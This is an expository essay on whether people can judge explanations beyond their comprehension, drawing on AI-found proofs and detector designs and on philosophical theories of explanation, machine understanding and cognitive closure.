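# Human evaluation of explanations that exceed human comprehension

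## The question and the ideas it rests on

People often have to decide whether to accept an explanation from someone who knows more than they do, and computer systems now produce proofs and scientific theories that no person fully follows. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. He had found the proof with the company's model Claude. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two organisations that support the proof-checking software Lean and its mathematics library certified the proof as correct the next day. But Alpöge had conceded that his own summary of the parts Claude worked out "might make zero sense", according to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*.

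For most of the history of mathematics, convincing people that a result was true and explaining why it was true were the same act, because only someone who followed the reasoning could check it, as Hindustan Times points out. In other fields, people have long known that something works without knowing why. *The Legibility Problem* (2026), an essay by the computational biologist Matthew Carter, gives the example of the diabetes drug metformin, which millions of people have taken over more than 70 years, though researchers still do not fully understand how it works. Carter expects AI systems to make discoveries in terms that people cannot follow. He separates this worry about AI's output from the effort to see what happens inside a neural network, the kind of program on which most current AI runs.

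### Knowing, being told and understanding

Suppose a homeowner returns to find that her house has burned down. She can see from the blackened walls that there was a fire, and an investigator tells her that faulty wiring caused it. She now knows the cause by testimony, which means that she accepts it as true because someone else says so. This is a perfectly good way to know something, and it is how most people know their own date of birth. But she may still have no idea how a wire can set a house on fire.

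Suppose the investigator goes on to explain that the insulation on a cable had worn through, the current arced across the gap, and the heat lit the dry timber beside it. If the owner follows this, she can work out for herself that the fire would not have started with the power off, that a new cable would have prevented it, and that the house next door, which has wiring of the same age, may be in danger. She has gained understanding why, which is a grasp of how a fact depends on its reasons or causes. The philosopher Robert Nozick, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) quotes, drew a similar distinction. He held that an explanation shows a thing's actual connections with other things, while understanding also includes the connections it would have had in other circumstances.

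The investigator in this story is the explainer, the person or system that produces an explanation. The owner is the judge, who must decide whether the explanation is correct or good. A stronger explainer is one who understands the subject better than the audience does. The same person can be an explainer at one time and a judge at another. For example, the investigator becomes a judge when a chemist explains to him what the residue on the floorboards means.

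An explanation answers the question of why something is so, which is different from giving evidence that it is so. Soot on the ceiling is excellent evidence of a fire but doesn't explain it. Some writers use the word "explanation" more loosely. *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2019) treats the ideal explanation of a decision as a proof that the decision was correct. Its example is a chess program that sacrifices its queen and then shows that the sacrifice forces checkmate in twelve moves. In this case the proof is nearly the same as an explanation, because anyone who plays through the moves sees what the sacrifice was for. But a proof can also establish a result step by step without helping readers understand what the result depends on.

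Most philosophers hold that understanding why also requires the explanation to be true. In an example from Duncan Pritchard, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* retells, someone blames an arsonist for a house fire that faulty wiring started. This person does not understand why the house burned down, even if the explanation is coherent, but may well have a sense of understanding, the feeling of having understood. Carl Hempel warned that a poor explanation can resolve a questioner's perplexity and still be worthless to science. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Henk de Regt later argued that the feeling is neither necessary nor sufficient for actual understanding. This is a problem for judges of explanations, because the feeling is usually the first evidence they have.

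Understanding a whole subject, as opposed to a single fact, comes in degrees, and on some accounts a person can understand a subject despite a fair amount of error. Catherine Elgin gives the example of a second grader who believes that human beings descended from apes. The belief is strictly false, since humans and the other great apes share an ancestor that was not an ape. Elgin holds that the child still has some grasp of evolution, and a better one than a child who thinks that humans did not evolve. Her critics reply that a person whose view has a falsehood at its centre does not understand the subject. When nobody can hope to follow an explanation completely, it matters a good deal how much error and how many gaps are compatible with understanding.

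### Four things a judge may have to decide

A judge who asks "Is this explanation any good?" may mean at least four different things. She may want to know whether the conclusion is true. She may want to know whether the explanation is correct, meaning that the reasons or causes in it are real and have the role it gives them. She may want to know whether it is a good explanation, since a correct one can still be bad. Or she may want to know whether it is useful to her.

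Yampolskiy sketches an example that shows how far the answers can diverge. A bank's AI system weighs a hundred facts about a mortgage applicant and turns her down as a poor risk. Suppose this conclusion is true, and she would have fallen behind on her payments. Asked why it reached that conclusion, the system might name the two facts that counted most, say her existing debts and a short time in her job. If it presents those two as the whole reason, the explanation is incorrect, because the other 98 facts also contributed, and the decision might have been different based on those two alone. The system might instead print all hundred facts with the weight it gave to each. That explanation is correct but bad, because no reader will be able to find the pattern that decided the matter in the printout.

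How useful each version is depends on who is trying to understand it, as Yampolskiy says of explanations in general. An applicant who wants to know what to change before she reapplies may get more from the short, incorrect version, provided that debts and time in the job really are where a change would help most. An auditor who suspects that the bank discriminates by postcode cannot use that version, but might learn a lot from the printout with the help of a statistics program. Truth and correctness do not depend on the audience, but theories of explanation disagree about whether goodness does.

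In mathematics, people can be certain that a conclusion is true and still lack a good explanation of it. According to *Moonshine Conjecture Formalized* (2026), a paper on checking advanced mathematics by computer, proofs not only guarantee that a theorem is correct but also turn observed patterns into general principles and expose the conditions on which a conclusion depends. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard, who put his confidence in Alpöge's proof at 98 or 99%, told The New York Times that "we really wanted to know why it was true," in remarks repeated by Hindustan Times.

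At that point Maynard was relying on a certificate, which lets a weaker party check a claim without knowing how anyone found it or why it holds. For example, anybody can check a completed sudoku in a minute by confirming that each row, column and box contains every digit once, but the filled grid gives no hint of how the solver got there. A certificate helps a judge decide whether a conclusion is true, but it may be no help with the other questions.

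### Four ways to exceed a judge

People can also fail to understand explanations for quite different reasons, the simplest of which is length. *Moonshine Conjecture Formalized* notes that any mathematical proof breaks down into tiny steps, each routine enough for a computer to check. A proof can therefore be too long for anyone to read even if no single step is hard. Alpöge's proof was about 17 million lines of code.

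An explanation may instead demand more training than a life allows. A juror might have to weigh the combined testimony of a pathologist, a metallurgist and a statistician. She could have learned any one of these fields in ten years, but not all three before the verdict, and an explanation that drew on thirty such fields would be out of reach for anybody working alone. Specialists meet the same limit near their own fields. The Associated Press' *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* quotes Alpöge describing himself as presenting his argument "before having mastered a massive neighbourhood around its mathematics". Volume has a similar effect. Carter recalls a short story by Steven Peck in which AI researchers produce eight million papers a day, and the physicists at a university, who could presumably read any one of them, idle away their careers.

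Other explanations use concepts the judge lacks. A physician trained before the germ theory of disease could read every word of a modern report on an infection and miss its point, because he had no concept of living things too small to see that make people ill. More time with the report would not help him much. He would need to learn that concept and much of a new way of thinking about illness. Carter says such changes have historically taken generations, and he fears that AI systems could compress them into years or months. The hardest case would be an alien concept, one that a machine uses but nobody can put into terms people understand.

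Finally, some explanations might be impossible for any human to grasp, even with unlimited time, the best teacher and the right vocabulary. Philosophers call this supposed limit cognitive closure. A kind of mind is closed to certain truths if it can never reach or grasp them. Yampolskiy claims that people will run into this limit with advanced AI systems. He defines incomprehensibility as the impossibility of any human completely understanding a wholly accurate explanation of certain decisions by an intelligent system. Complete understanding is a strict standard, since a person could fall short of it and still grasp what matters.

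How much length, training and missing concepts obstruct a judge depends on who she is and how much time and help she has, and effort may overcome all three. In October 2026 the AI company OpenAI released a 49-page proof of a weaker relative of the Riemann hypothesis. A few weeks later Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University reported that he had cut the argument to half a page, according to Superinteressante's *Por que os matemáticos ainda não conseguem ler a prova de Riemann*. Alpöge's proof was also made easier to read. Within about two weeks a team in Zagreb had used its own AI tools to turn the code into an article for human readers, as srednja.hr's *Velik uspjeh profesora PMF-a* reports. On 2 December Olga Holtz of the University of California, Berkeley, published a six-page account of the central argument, which MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026) describes.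 But a long proof may turn out to have no short version, and a person may not have enough years left to complete the training.

People disagree about whether some things are permanently beyond all human understanding. A judge's confusion about an explanation is little evidence that she has reached such a limit, because a concept she could learn with a year of study and one she could never learn seem much the same to her.

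### The three questions

The first question is whether people can judge explanations that exceed their comprehension in any of these ways, and how. The owner of the burnt house did not have to become an electrician to decide whether to believe the investigator. She could ask to see the damaged cable, find out how often he had been right before, question him, or call in a second investigator. Each of these checks has some counterpart when the explainer is a machine, but it is still unsettled which of the four questions a judge can answer with each one.

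A more theoretical question is what philosophers' accounts of explanation and understanding imply for such cases. If an explanation must make something clear to somebody, then seventeen million lines that make nothing clear to anyone might not count as one. If an explanation is instead a record of what really depends on what, those lines could be a good explanation even without a human reader.

The last question is whether human understanding is still valuable once machines understand more than people do. Suppose a system could diagnose every electrical fault in the owner's new house and repair it before she noticed. She would be safe without knowing how a worn cable can set a beam on fire. Would she have lost anything by never learning this, and would a town lose anything if nobody there knew it?

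## Whether something no human understands can be an explanation

The physicist Mario Krenn and two colleagues recently used AI algorithms to design detectors for gravitational waves, the faint ripples in space from events such as star collisions. Hundreds of researchers had worked on such detectors for twenty to thirty years, yet the algorithms found more than a dozen designs that should in theory be more sensitive. Krenn and Champion (2026) report in *Philosophy of Autonomous Science* that the physicists could calculate what each design would do, by hand or with software, but that after half a year of analysis they still did not understand why the designs worked.

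Philosophers disagree about whether the detectors' sensitivity already has an explanation that nobody has managed to follow, or will have one only once somebody can follow it. On objective theories, an explanation is a relation in the world or between statements, and it holds whether or not anyone grasps it. On audience-relative theories, an explanation must be able to give someone understanding, so an account that nobody can understand may not be an explanation.

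### Theories without an audience

The best-known objective theory comes from Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Explanation*, Hempel's papers and the reaction to them have shaped most of the later debate. Hempel and Oppenheim's *Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (1948) begins with the example of a mercury thermometer plunged into hot water. The mercury drops briefly before it rises, because the glass warms and expands first, which leaves more room for the mercury. Then the mercury warms too, and it expands much more than glass does.

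Hempel and Oppenheim treat this account as a deduction. Some of its premises describe particular conditions, such as that the tube is made of glass and is now in hot water. Others are general laws about how glass and mercury expand. They set four requirements:

- The description of the event must follow logically from the premises.
- The premises must include general laws that the deduction actually needs.
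- It must be possible, at least in principle, to test the premises by experiment or observation.
- The premises must be true.

They required an explanation's premises to be true, not just strongly supported by the evidence. Under the weaker requirement, which they considered, an explanation could be correct in one century and incorrect in the next, when new evidence came in. They thought it more sensible to say that such an explanation had never been correct. A judge's opinion therefore has no bearing on whether an explanation is correct, and none of the four requirements refers to a reader.

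By Hempel and Oppenheim's standard, Krenn and his colleagues already had an explanation, because they could calculate the detector's sensitivity from the laws of physics and a description of the detector. They were still puzzled. Krenn and Champion note that some of the philosophers who built theories of explanation set understanding aside as a psychological matter. That keeps the theory consistent, but it means that a person can have a complete explanation and still lack the understanding she wanted from it.

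Treating deduction as explanation also admits arguments that hardly anyone would call explanations. *The Second Decade (1958-67)*, Wesley Salmon's history of the debate, describes an example from Sylvain Bromberger. Because light travels in straight lines, a flagpole of height h on level ground casts a shadow of length s = h / tan θ when the sun is at an angle θ above the horizon. Anyone who knows the height and the angle can deduce the shadow's length, and this explains why the shadow is that long. The equation also gives h = s × tan θ, so anyone who knows the shadow's length and the angle can deduce the pole's height, but few people would accept that the shadow's length explains the pole's height.

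Salmon's answer is that the pole causes the shadow, not the other way around. In his theory, which Woodward discusses in *The Causal Mechanical Model of Explanation*, to explain an event is to show how it fits into the causal structure of the world. A barometer's sharp fall lets a sailor predict a storm, but on this theory it does not explain the storm, because atmospheric conditions cause both.

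James Woodward's own theory is based on what would happen if someone intervened. If a groundskeeper saws two metres off the pole, the shadow shrinks. If she instead shortens the shadow by shining a floodlight on its far end, the pole stays the same height. The shadow therefore depends on the pole under intervention, but not vice versa.

Philip Kitcher, building on work by Michael Friedman, instead judged explanations by how well a set of arguments unifies what we know. On his account, the best explanations belong to the system that derives the most facts from the fewest patterns of reasoning. People can explain the size of almost any object by describing how someone made it or how it grew, even if it is a flagpole in the dark that casts no shadow. Deriving heights from shadows would add another pattern without covering any new facts.

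Salmon, Woodward and Kitcher disagree about why a flagpole's height explains the length of its shadow but not the reverse, but all three can allow for an explanation that no human understands. If the arrangement of mirrors and light paths in a detector makes it sensitive, its sensitivity depends on that arrangement whether or not any physicist understands how.

### Theories with an audience

Bas van Fraassen (1980), in *The Scientific Image*, holds that an explanation is an answer to a why-question, and that context determines which question someone is asking. He divides a why-question into three parts: a topic, a set of alternatives to contrast it with, and a relation that determines what counts as relevant. When the owner of a burnt house asks why it burned down, she may want to know why hers burned and the neighbour's did not. Her insurer may use the same words to ask whose negligence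 was responsible, so an answer that satisfies one can be useless to the other.

Van Fraassen tells a story in which a tower's shadow seems to explain its height, the reverse of the flagpole case. A guest at a French country house asks why the tower casts such a long shadow over the terrace. His host says that he built it 175 feet tall because Marie Antoinette would have been 175 years old that year, and that the height determines the shadow. A housemaid later tells the guest that the host had killed a maid he loved, and vowed that at every sunset the tower's shadow would cover the terrace where he first declared his love. She says the tower had to be so tall to fulfil that vow.

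But the host's desire for a shadow, rather than the shadow itself, explains the tower's height, and he had that desire before he built the tower. Van Fraassen himself says that the context has shifted attention from one sort of cause to another, namely a person's desires. Salmon could accept this. The story is good evidence that an audience's interests determine which causes to mention, but much weaker evidence that they determine what depends on what.

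In a related objection, Kitcher and Salmon argued that if van Fraassen puts no limit on what counts as relevant, anything can explain anything, provided somebody is interested in the connection. If he does set limits, he has to accept that theories can have an objective merit beyond fitting the observations, which he denies.

Van Fraassen's theory also makes explanation depend more on people's interests than on what they can follow. The philosopher Henk de Regt's work is more relevant to the detectors. According to a review of his *Understanding Scientific Understanding* (2017), he considers a theory intelligible to scientists in a given context if they can recognise its characteristic consequences qualitatively, without exact calculation. They understand a phenomenon when they have an explanation of it that is based on an intelligible theory, fits the evidence and is consistent. This describes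 quite well what Krenn's team was missing. They could calculate the effect of a change to a detector, but they could not look at the design and see roughly what the change would do.

Whether scientists can see this depends on their skills, so the same theory may be intelligible to one group and not to another. De Regt and Dieks (2003), in *A Contextual Approach to Scientific Understanding*, add that a theory's intelligibility can change over time. De Regt accepts that in some contexts shadows explain heights. The reviewer finds this puzzling because it is unclear whether de Regt's criterion is meant to identify the explanations that give understanding or to define what an explanation is. In the first case, the detector calculation can be a correct explanation that gives no one understanding. The reviewer also worries that a contrived story could be intelligible, consistent and compatible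 with the evidence without giving any real understanding.

In *Idealization and the Aims of Science* (2017), Angela Potochnik argues that scientists simplify because the world is complicated and people can only keep track of so much. They leave out most of what they know about a system and describe parts of it falsely, for example by ignoring friction. In her view, which pattern of causes explains an event also depends partly on the interests of the people asking. Creatures with larger memories might have no use for many of our explanations and might rely on others that we couldn't use.

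The two families may be closer than they look. Woodward and Ross (2021), in *Notes to Scientific Explanation*, suggest that a theory is thoroughly pragmatic only if it makes explanations depend on context in a way that spelling out the context can't remove. For example, someone might claim that a certain diagram explains to anyone with a doctorate in optics why a detector is so sensitive. The claim mentions an audience, but whether it is true doesn't depend on who makes it. Much of what de Regt says about skills could be put in this form. Someone with an objective theory could then agree with him about who can understand what, and disagree only about whether an account that nobody can use should be called an explanation.

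### The argument from audience

A defender of the audience-relative view can argue that an explanation no human can understand is impossible. Explanations exist to give understanding, so something that cannot give an audience understanding does not explain anything to that audience. Humans are the only audience, so something no human can understand does not explain anything.

The claim that explanations exist to give understanding is open to dispute. Hempel and Oppenheim thought explanation mattered because it lets people anticipate new events and to some extent control them. Van Fraassen thought scientists are right to look for explanations because the search leads to simpler and more unified theories that are more likely to fit the evidence. An explanation that nobody understood might still serve these purposes. And even if explanations do exist to give understanding, one that cannot do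 so is still an explanation, just as a lifeboat that drifts out of everyone's reach is still a lifeboat.

It is hard to deny that something explains nothing to an audience if it gives them no understanding. But Bromberger, as Salmon recounts, distinguished explaining something to someone from two other uses of "explain". A teacher explains the tides to her class. Newton explained the tides by becoming able to explain them to people who could follow, and would have done so even if he had never told anyone. A theory can also explain something, as when we say that the kinetic theory of gases explains the behaviour of vapours. The argument that something no human understands cannot be an explanation starts from what a teacher does for a class and ends with a conclusion about what a theory does.

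A defender could reply that a theory explains something only because somebody could use the theory to explain it to another person. Bromberger is little help here, since he admitted that he had no adequate account of how theories explain. But he defined a "b-predicament", in which a question has a right answer that a particular person cannot conceive. He expected that a tutor could usually get people out of it, but the definition doesn't guarantee this. It would also make no sense if a why-question had no right answer until the person asking could think of it. Before Newton, mariners knew that the tides follow the moon, but not why. It would be odd to say that no explanation existed then.

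The remaining claim is that humans are the only audience for explanations. This used to be a safe assumption, because nobody else asked for them. But suppose one AI system works out why the new detectors are so sensitive and passes its account to another, which uses it to predict which changes would spoil a design and then to produce a better one. The second system seems to have had something explained to it. Something a little like this already happens in training. As Chen, Grimm and colleagues note in *Machine understanding* (2026), developers use "teacher" models to train smaller "student" models, though it is an open question whether the two understand a subject equally well.

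The defender might instead say that humans are the only audience that matters to us. That could be true, but it shows only that something no human can understand is not an explanation for humans, which an objective theorist can accept. To keep the original conclusion, the defender has to hold that machines cannot understand explanations.

### What it means for a machine to understand more

Chen and colleagues propose that anyone discussing whether a system understands something should first specify the system, what it is supposed to understand, and what they mean by understanding. They illustrate the last point with two imaginary programs that predict how far an object will have fallen after a given time. LOOK-UP stores a table of past measurements. EQUATION calculates the distance from the formula d = ½gt², where g is the acceleration due to gravity and t is the time. On one test, LOOK-UP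 gets 83% of the answers right and EQUATION gets 76%, because the formula ignores air resistance.

If understanding consists in doing well on the test, LOOK-UP understands falling objects better than EQUATION. On what Chen and colleagues call model-based accounts, understanding depends on what is inside the system, and EQUATION understands better because it represents how distance depends on time. Ability-based accounts, on which understanding depends on what the system can do, can also favour EQUATION if the abilities include dealing with new cases, because LOOK-UP has no answer for a time that is not in its table.

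Some philosophers also require the system to have the right history, such as a causal connection to the thing it supposedly understands. A program that learned to label photographs of strawberries has such a connection to strawberries. Another proposed requirement is that the system must have certain experiences. Perhaps nobody can understand grief without some sense of what it feels like, though this kind of requirement is less plausible for gravitational-wave detectors.

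The claim that a machine understands *more* than people therefore has several possible meanings. Its model may contain principles that are more basic, as Newton's laws are more basic than Kepler's laws of planetary motion, which follow from them. It may succeed in a wider range of situations or answer more questions about what would have happened if things had been different. It may have more direct connections with the subject, or richer experience of it. A system can be ahead in one of these ways and behind in another. Chen and colleagues mention a system trained on taxi routes that predicted routes well, although the map implicit in its predictions contained streets that could not exist. Similarly, Krenn's algorithms found the detector designs, but this does not show that the algorithms understand them, and it may be that no person or machine yet does.

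There are also arguments that machines cannot understand at all. Many philosophers treat understanding as a kind of knowledge, and knowledge normally requires belief, which AI systems may not have. But Daniel Wilkenfeld argues that understanding does not need full belief, using a case that Hannon describes in *Recent Work in the Epistemology of Understanding*. An expert works out exactly how faulty seals caused the *Challenger* space shuttle to explode. A cover-up then reduces his confidence in this to about 30%, though he still remembers the detailed model. Wilkenfeld thinks the expert still understands why the shuttle exploded. Hannon doubts this, because the expert would not give the seals as the reason if asked. Chen and colleagues suggest avoiding the issue by counting representations with the right causal content even if they are not beliefs.

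In *A New Account of Pragmatic Understanding* (2025), Stuart argues that no current or near-future algorithm has pragmatic understanding, which requires skills that the system is responsible for having and whose development deserves praise. A radiologist who has learned to spot tumours in X-rays has this kind of understanding, but someone who merely has good eyesight does not. Stuart distinguishes it from explanatory understanding, which roughly means grasping a correct explanation. His argument could therefore be right even if a machine can be the audience for an explanation.

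For the detectors, it seems most reasonable to judge understanding by a system's model and its abilities. People could then investigate whether some machine understands the detectors, and it is no longer safe to assume that humans are the only audience.

### Testing a machine by having it teach

De Regt's criterion is hard to apply to a computer because it depends on what scientists can see without exact calculation, and computers work by calculating. In *On Scientific Understanding with Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Krenn and colleagues therefore suggested that an AI system has understanding if it can pass that understanding on to a human expert. In their test, a student learns a theory from a teacher, who may be a person or a machine. A referee then questions the student and the teacher separately. A machine teacher passes if the referee finds no difference in quality between its explanations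 and the student's.

The referee has to ask questions that go beyond the lesson. Stephen Grimm, in an entry on understanding for *The Routledge Companion to Epistemology*, points out that someone who knows only from being told that a jostled table spilled a cup of coffee may be unable to say whether a harder knock would also have spilled it. Similarly, a student who could only repeat the machine's lesson might be unable to answer questions that go beyond it.

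Krenn and Champion acknowledge that this method does not scale, and they want a criterion that a computer can apply. A deeper problem is that a student's failure to learn does not show that the machine lacks understanding. The machine may understand the subject but teach it badly, or the student may be incapable of learning it. A mathematician who cannot teach calculus to a three-year-old may still know calculus. If a subject is as far beyond adults as calculus is beyond that child, a machine that understood it perfectly would fail to teach it, just as a machine that did not understand it would.

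So if a machine can pass its understanding on to a human expert, that is decent evidence that it understands, but failure is much weaker evidence that it doesn't. This would be tolerable in a test but is a serious fault in a definition. If "understands" meant "can pass its understanding on to a human expert", no machine could understand anything that people are unable to learn. Anyone who used this definition to defend the argument from audience would be assuming that humans set the limit, which is what the argument was supposed to prove.

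An ability-based test avoids this. The machine could predict how a hundred unfamiliar changes would affect a detector, without running a full simulation, and the physicists could check its predictions with their own software. They would not need to learn from it why the designs work. The test would have to include real surprises because, as Chen and colleagues warn, a score is weaker evidence of understanding once developers have optimised a system to achieve it.

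### What follows for a human judge

If an objective theory of explanation is right, a machine's explanation may be correct even if no human can follow it, so a judge's confusion is not evidence against it. She can still test its predictions, but accurate predictions don't show that the explanation is correct. A sailor who kept a careful log would find that a falling barometer predicts storms very well, but the barometer doesn't explain them. Similarly, a machine's account could pass every test of its predictions that the judge knows how to run and still be wrong about the cause.

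If an audience-relative theory is right, the same account may not be an explanation for us, and the judge's own failure to understand it is some evidence that it isn't. That failure does not show whether the machine's conclusion is true, or whether another machine could make good use of the account. Her verdict may also be temporary. Krenn's group used to need weeks to understand a new quantum-optics experiment that a computer had designed. Then they wrote Theseus, a program that represents such experiments as simplified graphs, and found they could usually understand its solutions immediately.

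## Whether some explanations are beyond people in principle

Krenn's group needed only a new program to make sense of its quantum-optics experiments, but some philosophers think people will never understand certain other explanations, whatever tools they build. Colin McGinn, who introduced the term "cognitive closure", makes the most detailed case for this.

### The argument for closure

In *Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?*, McGinn (1989) calls a type of mind closed to a property or theory if its ways of forming concepts do not allow it to grasp that property or understand that theory. His first premise is that minds, like bodies, are products of evolution and differ in what they can do. An armadillo cannot solve arithmetic problems, and a monkey presumably cannot form the concept of an electron.

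McGinn's second premise is that the world does not depend on what any mind can conceive. Electrons exist whether or not monkeys can think about them. So there could be true theories that we cannot grasp, just as monkeys cannot grasp the theory of electrons. He admits that the argument so far shows only that such theories are possible.

The linguist Noam Chomsky draws a stronger conclusion from the same biology. He divides open questions into problems, which human minds are equipped to solve, and mysteries, which are beyond them. Chomsky (2014), in *Science, Mind, and Limits of Understanding*, holds that the existence of mysteries is a truism for anyone who accepts modern biology. The genes that let a human embryo grow arms and legs also prevent it from growing wings, and he expects mental capacities to have limits for the same reason. Rats never learn to run a maze that depends on prime numbers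 because they lack the concept. Mysteries vary by species, since ants and bees navigate by instinct in ways that people can match only with instruments.

This makes it likely that human thought has limits of some kind, but not that any true theory lies beyond them. The English alphabet is also limited, with only 26 letters, but people can write any English sentence with it. The dispute is whether the human capacity to form concepts is more like a rat's or more like an alphabet.

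*Why philosophers believe we've reached peak human intelligence* (2019), an essay by the philosopher Maarten Boudry in The Next Web, recounts Daniel Dennett's objection to the comparison with animals. A dog will never find out whether there is a largest prime number, but it cannot understand the question either. People do understand the question of how the brain produces consciousness. Animals are therefore not examples of the kind of mind McGinn needs, one that can ask a question but can never grasp the answer.

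McGinn described an imaginary mind that can form only ideas copied from its perceptions, which is how David Hume thought human minds work. It might notice that gas in a sealed container presses harder on the walls when heated, and wonder why. But the answer involves molecules too small to perceive, so it could never understand why. The example shows that the idea of a mind closed to some explanations is coherent, but not that human minds are closed in this way.

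McGinn offers consciousness as a real case of something that people cannot, in principle, explain. He assumes that some natural property of the brain, P, explains why brains are conscious. People could look for P by introspection or by studying the brain. Introspection reveals what pain is like, but not how pain depends on the brain. Studying the brain relies on the senses, which present things laid out in space, and McGinn thinks that no arrangement of things in space would make it clear why a brain is conscious. Scientists can also infer things they cannot perceive. They arrived at molecules, for example, by thinking of smaller objects of the same general kind as the ones they could see. But McGinn argues that inference from physical observations introduces only what is needed to explain those observations, and that P is not needed.

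If McGinn is right, more intelligence would not help people understand P, the property of the brain that explains consciousness. He thinks P may be quite simple, but that our descendants would miss it however large their brains grew, as long as they formed their concepts of the world from perception and introspection. An explanation could then fit on one page and still be beyond human understanding, whereas the obvious obstacle with Alpöge's seventeen million lines is their length.

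### Finding a theory and grasping it

Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, reply that McGinn confuses two kinds of failure. People might be unable to represent some part of the world, so they could never produce a true theory of it, or they might have the true theory but be unable to find it intuitive. Neither failure implies the other. Ptolemy's astronomy, which put the earth at the centre, made sense to people for centuries but was false.

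*The end of science?* (Boudry, Vlerick and Edis, 2020) uses the tesseract, the four-dimensional equivalent of a cube, as an example of something people can understand but probably can't picture. Mathematicians can describe it exactly, and its edges are easy to count. Sliding a square through a third dimension produces a cube, which has two copies of the square's four corners, or eight. Sliding the cube through a fourth dimension produces a tesseract, which has 16 corners. The tesseract has two copies of the cube's 12 edges, plus an edge traced out by each of the cube's eight corners, for a total of 32.

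Vlerick and Boudry accuse McGinn of treating a failure to grasp a theory intuitively as an inability to find it. McGinn concludes that people cannot reach the true theory of consciousness, but his evidence, especially in a later book, is mostly bewilderment. He writes that the link between mind and brain is "numbingly difficult to make sense of" and makes the head spin. That may be a reason to expect that people would find the true theory unintuitive, but it is weak evidence that they could never find it.

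The accusation is only partly fair to McGinn's original paper, which argues that people cannot form the concept of P at all. That is a claim about what they can represent. McGinn considers whether people might already have the explanation and merely feel baffled by it, but he rejects this because he thinks we would stop being baffled if God gave us P. One step of his argument does depend on bafflement, however. He concludes that P is nothing we could perceive in the brain because nobody can imagine a perceptible property that would take the mystery away. This reason fails if the right property might leave people mystified. Vlerick and Boudry acknowledge that they have only answered an argument for closure, and have not shown that human minds are open to everything.

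Quantum mechanics is a good test of the distinction. In the theory, a particle can be in a superposition, which Vlerick and Boudry describe as being in two places at once. Richard Feynman, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on quantum theory, said that nobody understands it, yet its predictions are extremely accurate. If people are closed to the quantum world, closure is much less drastic than it sounds, because it did not stop them from finding a successful theory of that world. Otherwise, bewilderment is poor evidence of closure.

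Chomsky's favourite example, gravity, has the same difficulty. Isaac Newton thought it absurd that one body could act on another across empty space, but his theory required it. Chomsky says that physicists eventually stopped demanding that the world be intelligible and settled for intelligible theories about it. He concludes that nature proved to be beyond human understanding long ago. If so, however, his mysteries are compatible with three centuries of progress in physics.

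Bewilderment also wears off to some extent. Boudry, Vlerick and Edis write that a beginner in quantum mechanics has to trust the mathematics and calculate even trivial results, while an expert often knows roughly what to expect before doing the detailed calculation. That is close to what de Regt requires of an intelligible theory. Experts develop this ability partly by finding familiar things in the theory. For example, the uncertainty principle implies that a particle cannot have both a sharply defined position and a sharply defined momentum, and something similar is true of any wave. A short pulse on a rope has a fairly definite position but is a mixture of many wavelengths, while a long, regular ripple has a definite wavelength but no particular position. In symbols, Δx Δk ≥ ½, where Δx is the spread in position and Δk is the spread in k, which is 2π divided by the wavelength. Quantum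 theory adds that momentum is p = ħk, where ħ is a constant of nature, so Δx Δp ≥ ħ/2.

Other parts of quantum mechanics are harder to make intuitive. Quantum states involve complex numbers, and physicists square the sizes of these numbers to get probabilities, which is unlike anything in everyday life. So people come to understand the theory gradually, and perhaps never completely, but they could test it and build on it long before it felt natural to anyone.

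### A wall or a swamp

Boudry and his co-authors also object that the case for closure considers a single, unaided brain. Nobody can see X-rays, but film turns them into a visible picture. No scientist could follow the whole climate in her head, so scientists use mathematical models and computers. Probably no single physicist understands every detail of the 2012 discovery of the Higgs boson particle, but together physicists do.

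Such aids can build on one another. Ernest Rutherford pictured the atom as a tiny solar system. The idea that planets orbit the sun had once been hard to accept too, and Newton made orbits easier to understand by imagining a cannonball fired from a high mountain. Boudry and colleagues imagine extraterrestrial anthropologists who visited the earth 40,000 years ago and reported that humans would never conceive of curved space-time, because nothing in their evolution had prepared them for it. The report would have been wrong, even though human biology has not changed much since then.

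They therefore expect that if understanding has limits, each advance will take more effort than the last, but progress will never have to stop. They also think that anyone who declares a problem permanently insoluble should have to show that no possible combination of tools, including future ones, would help.

McGinn argues that instruments would not help. Film helps with X-rays by making them visible, but he denies that anything visible could lead to P. Mathematics poses a harder problem for his view. He concedes that mathematical concepts do not seem to come from perception or introspection, and that a mind that formed all its concepts without either might find the mind-body problem easy. People already form some concepts this way, so he needs to explain why they could not form the concept of P.

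The history of science is weak evidence for the optimists' view because it records only the theories that people managed to reach. If some truths were beyond us, the record would look much the same. Even without an absolute limit, an explanation could be too difficult for any one person to judge. A hundred specialists may understand a discovery between them even though none of them could follow the whole explanation. Boudry and colleagues accept that there may eventually be theories that nobody can grasp intuitively.

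### Are people universal explainers?

The physicist David Deutsch argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that people are universal explainers, who can in principle understand anything that any other being can. He models this claim on the discovery that a universal computer, unlike an adding machine, can carry out any procedure that any other computer can, given the right program and enough time and memory.

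A person with a pencil and unlimited paper is universal in this sense, because she can work through any program by hand. If understanding something consists in carrying out the right computation, then a person could understand whatever a cleverer mind understands by carrying out the same computation. The other mind might be faster or hold more in memory, but people can make up for that with notes and machines. On this view, a rat differs from a person as an adding machine differs from a computer, so we can't draw conclusions about people from what is true of rats and primes.

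One objection is that someone can follow a procedure step by step without understanding it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that researchers know every number inside an artificial neural network and can calculate exactly how it will respond to any input, but still do not understand how it works. A clerk who did the same calculation by hand would get the network's answer without knowing why it was right.

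A defender of Deutsch could say that the clerk, the paper and the program together understand the answer. That does little to help the clerk if she has to judge the answer herself. A better reply is that people can learn a cleverer mind's concepts and think with them, rather than imitate it with pencil and paper. But this assumes that human learning is universal, and the argument from computers shows only that people can follow any rule. McGinn could accept that and still deny that people can acquire every concept. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, who are sympathetic to Deutsch, leave it to future work to define universality for explanations and to prove that people have it.

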